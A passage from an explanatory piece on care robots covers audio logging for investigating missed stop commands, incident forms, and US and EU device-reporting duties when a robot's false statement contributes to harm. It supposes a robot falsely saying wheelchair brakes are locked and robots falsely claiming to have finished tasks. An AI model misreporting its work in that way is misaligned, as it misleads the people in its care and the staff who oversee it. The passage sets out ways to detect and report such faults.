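Keeping more data reduces privacy, because a microphone in someone's home picks up arguments, phone calls and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. But keeping no audio would make a missed stop command hard to investigate. If the detector didn't recognise the word, the log contains no stop command, and an investigator can't tell whether the user said "stop".

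A reasonable compromise is to keep only the audio recorded while the arm is moving. The software would store it on the device and delete it after a day unless something unusual happens, such as unexpected contact, a press of the stop button or a complaint. Commands and sensor readings reveal less about people's lives, so the software could keep them longer. The user should know when the robot is recording, and a light on the arm would let visitors know too. The robot would still record some private conversation, but for minutes a day instead of all day.

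### When the fault is a sentence

Suppose the woman with the wheelchair falls after the robot's false statement about her brakes. Staff will probably record only a fall, because the robot didn't touch her and no part broke. Unless somebody overheard the conversation, nobody will connect the fall with what the robot said. Incident forms for care robots should therefore have a field for what the robot said beforehand, and staff should save the log before it expires.

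If the robot is a medical device, the manufacturer may have to report the fall. US rules generally give manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. A malfunction is a failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended. If the specification covers only movement, a manufacturer could argue that a robot that moved correctly but made a false statement didn't malfunction. The specification should therefore include a requirement such as "the robot states that the brakes are locked only when the brake sensor confirms it", so that a false statement counts as a malfunction.

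European device law fits better because its definition of an incident includes inadequate information from the manufacturer as well as malfunctions, and a false spoken statement could plausibly count as either. Manufacturers usually have 15 days to report a serious incident, and they must also report a significant rise in less serious ones. This second duty could be valuable for robots that talk, because most false statements injure nobody. Someone checks the brakes or notices that the cup is missing. But if a robot's false claims to have finished a task rose from two to ten per 1,000 tasks after a model update, the increase would warn the manufacturer in time to act before anyone falls.

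For now, care robots that aren't medical devices face weaker rules on monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. By August 2028, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on both. These will cover only machinery with high-risk AI, so a companion robot could fall outside them if its manufacturer treats conversation as a convenience. A care home that buys such a robot can still use the contract to require a log that staff can read, notice of every model update and a person at the manufacturer who must respond when the robot says something false.
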